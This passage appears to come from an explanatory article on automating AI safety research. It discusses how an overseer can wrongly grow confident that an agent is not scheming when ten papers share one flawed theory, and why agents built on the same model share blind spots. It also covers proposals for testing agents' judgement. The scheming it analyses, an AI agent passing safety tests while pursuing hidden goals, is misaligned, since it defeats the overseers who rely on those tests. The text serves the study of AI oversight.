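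The other danger is that an overseer can combine accurate results into a badly wrong overall assessment. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest agent would certainly pass and a scheming agent would pass half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds against scheming are now 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming agent would pass every one of them. The risk is then about 9%, more than ninety times higher.

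Agents that share parameters and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions. An overseer who knows that the same model wrote all ten papers has reason to count them as fewer than ten pieces of evidence. Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem. They usually break a claim into parts that people can recombine by simple rules, but a safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

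Human scientists have these weaknesses too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took decades of experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Defenders of automation can fairly ask whether tired people competing with other companies would assess the next model any better. Agents are also easier to study than people in some ways. Developers can run the same agent on the same problem thousands of times, or plant errors in a set of papers and measure how many it finds, which no human team would tolerate for long. Critics reply that physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm, whereas a mistaken safety assessment might lead developers to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone notices the mistake.

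In 2026 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on the links in the chain by looking for better methods of weak-to-strong training, with performance gap recovered as the target. This task is convenient to automate because the researchers know the correct answers and can score each attempt. The critics worry about what will happen when agents also choose the targets. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty and people don't notice the flaw, every later agent that tries to improve scores on that measure will build on the mistake.

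The critics suggest two ways to test agents rather than concluding that developers should give up on automation. The first is to test them on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers know how each project turned out. The second is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, and to score these by how well another agent can use them to predict the rest of the findings. People would then have only a few results to examine closely. Both tests would show how well an agent judges evidence when the answer is known, but developers would still have to decide how far to trust its judgement about a successor that nobody has deployed.
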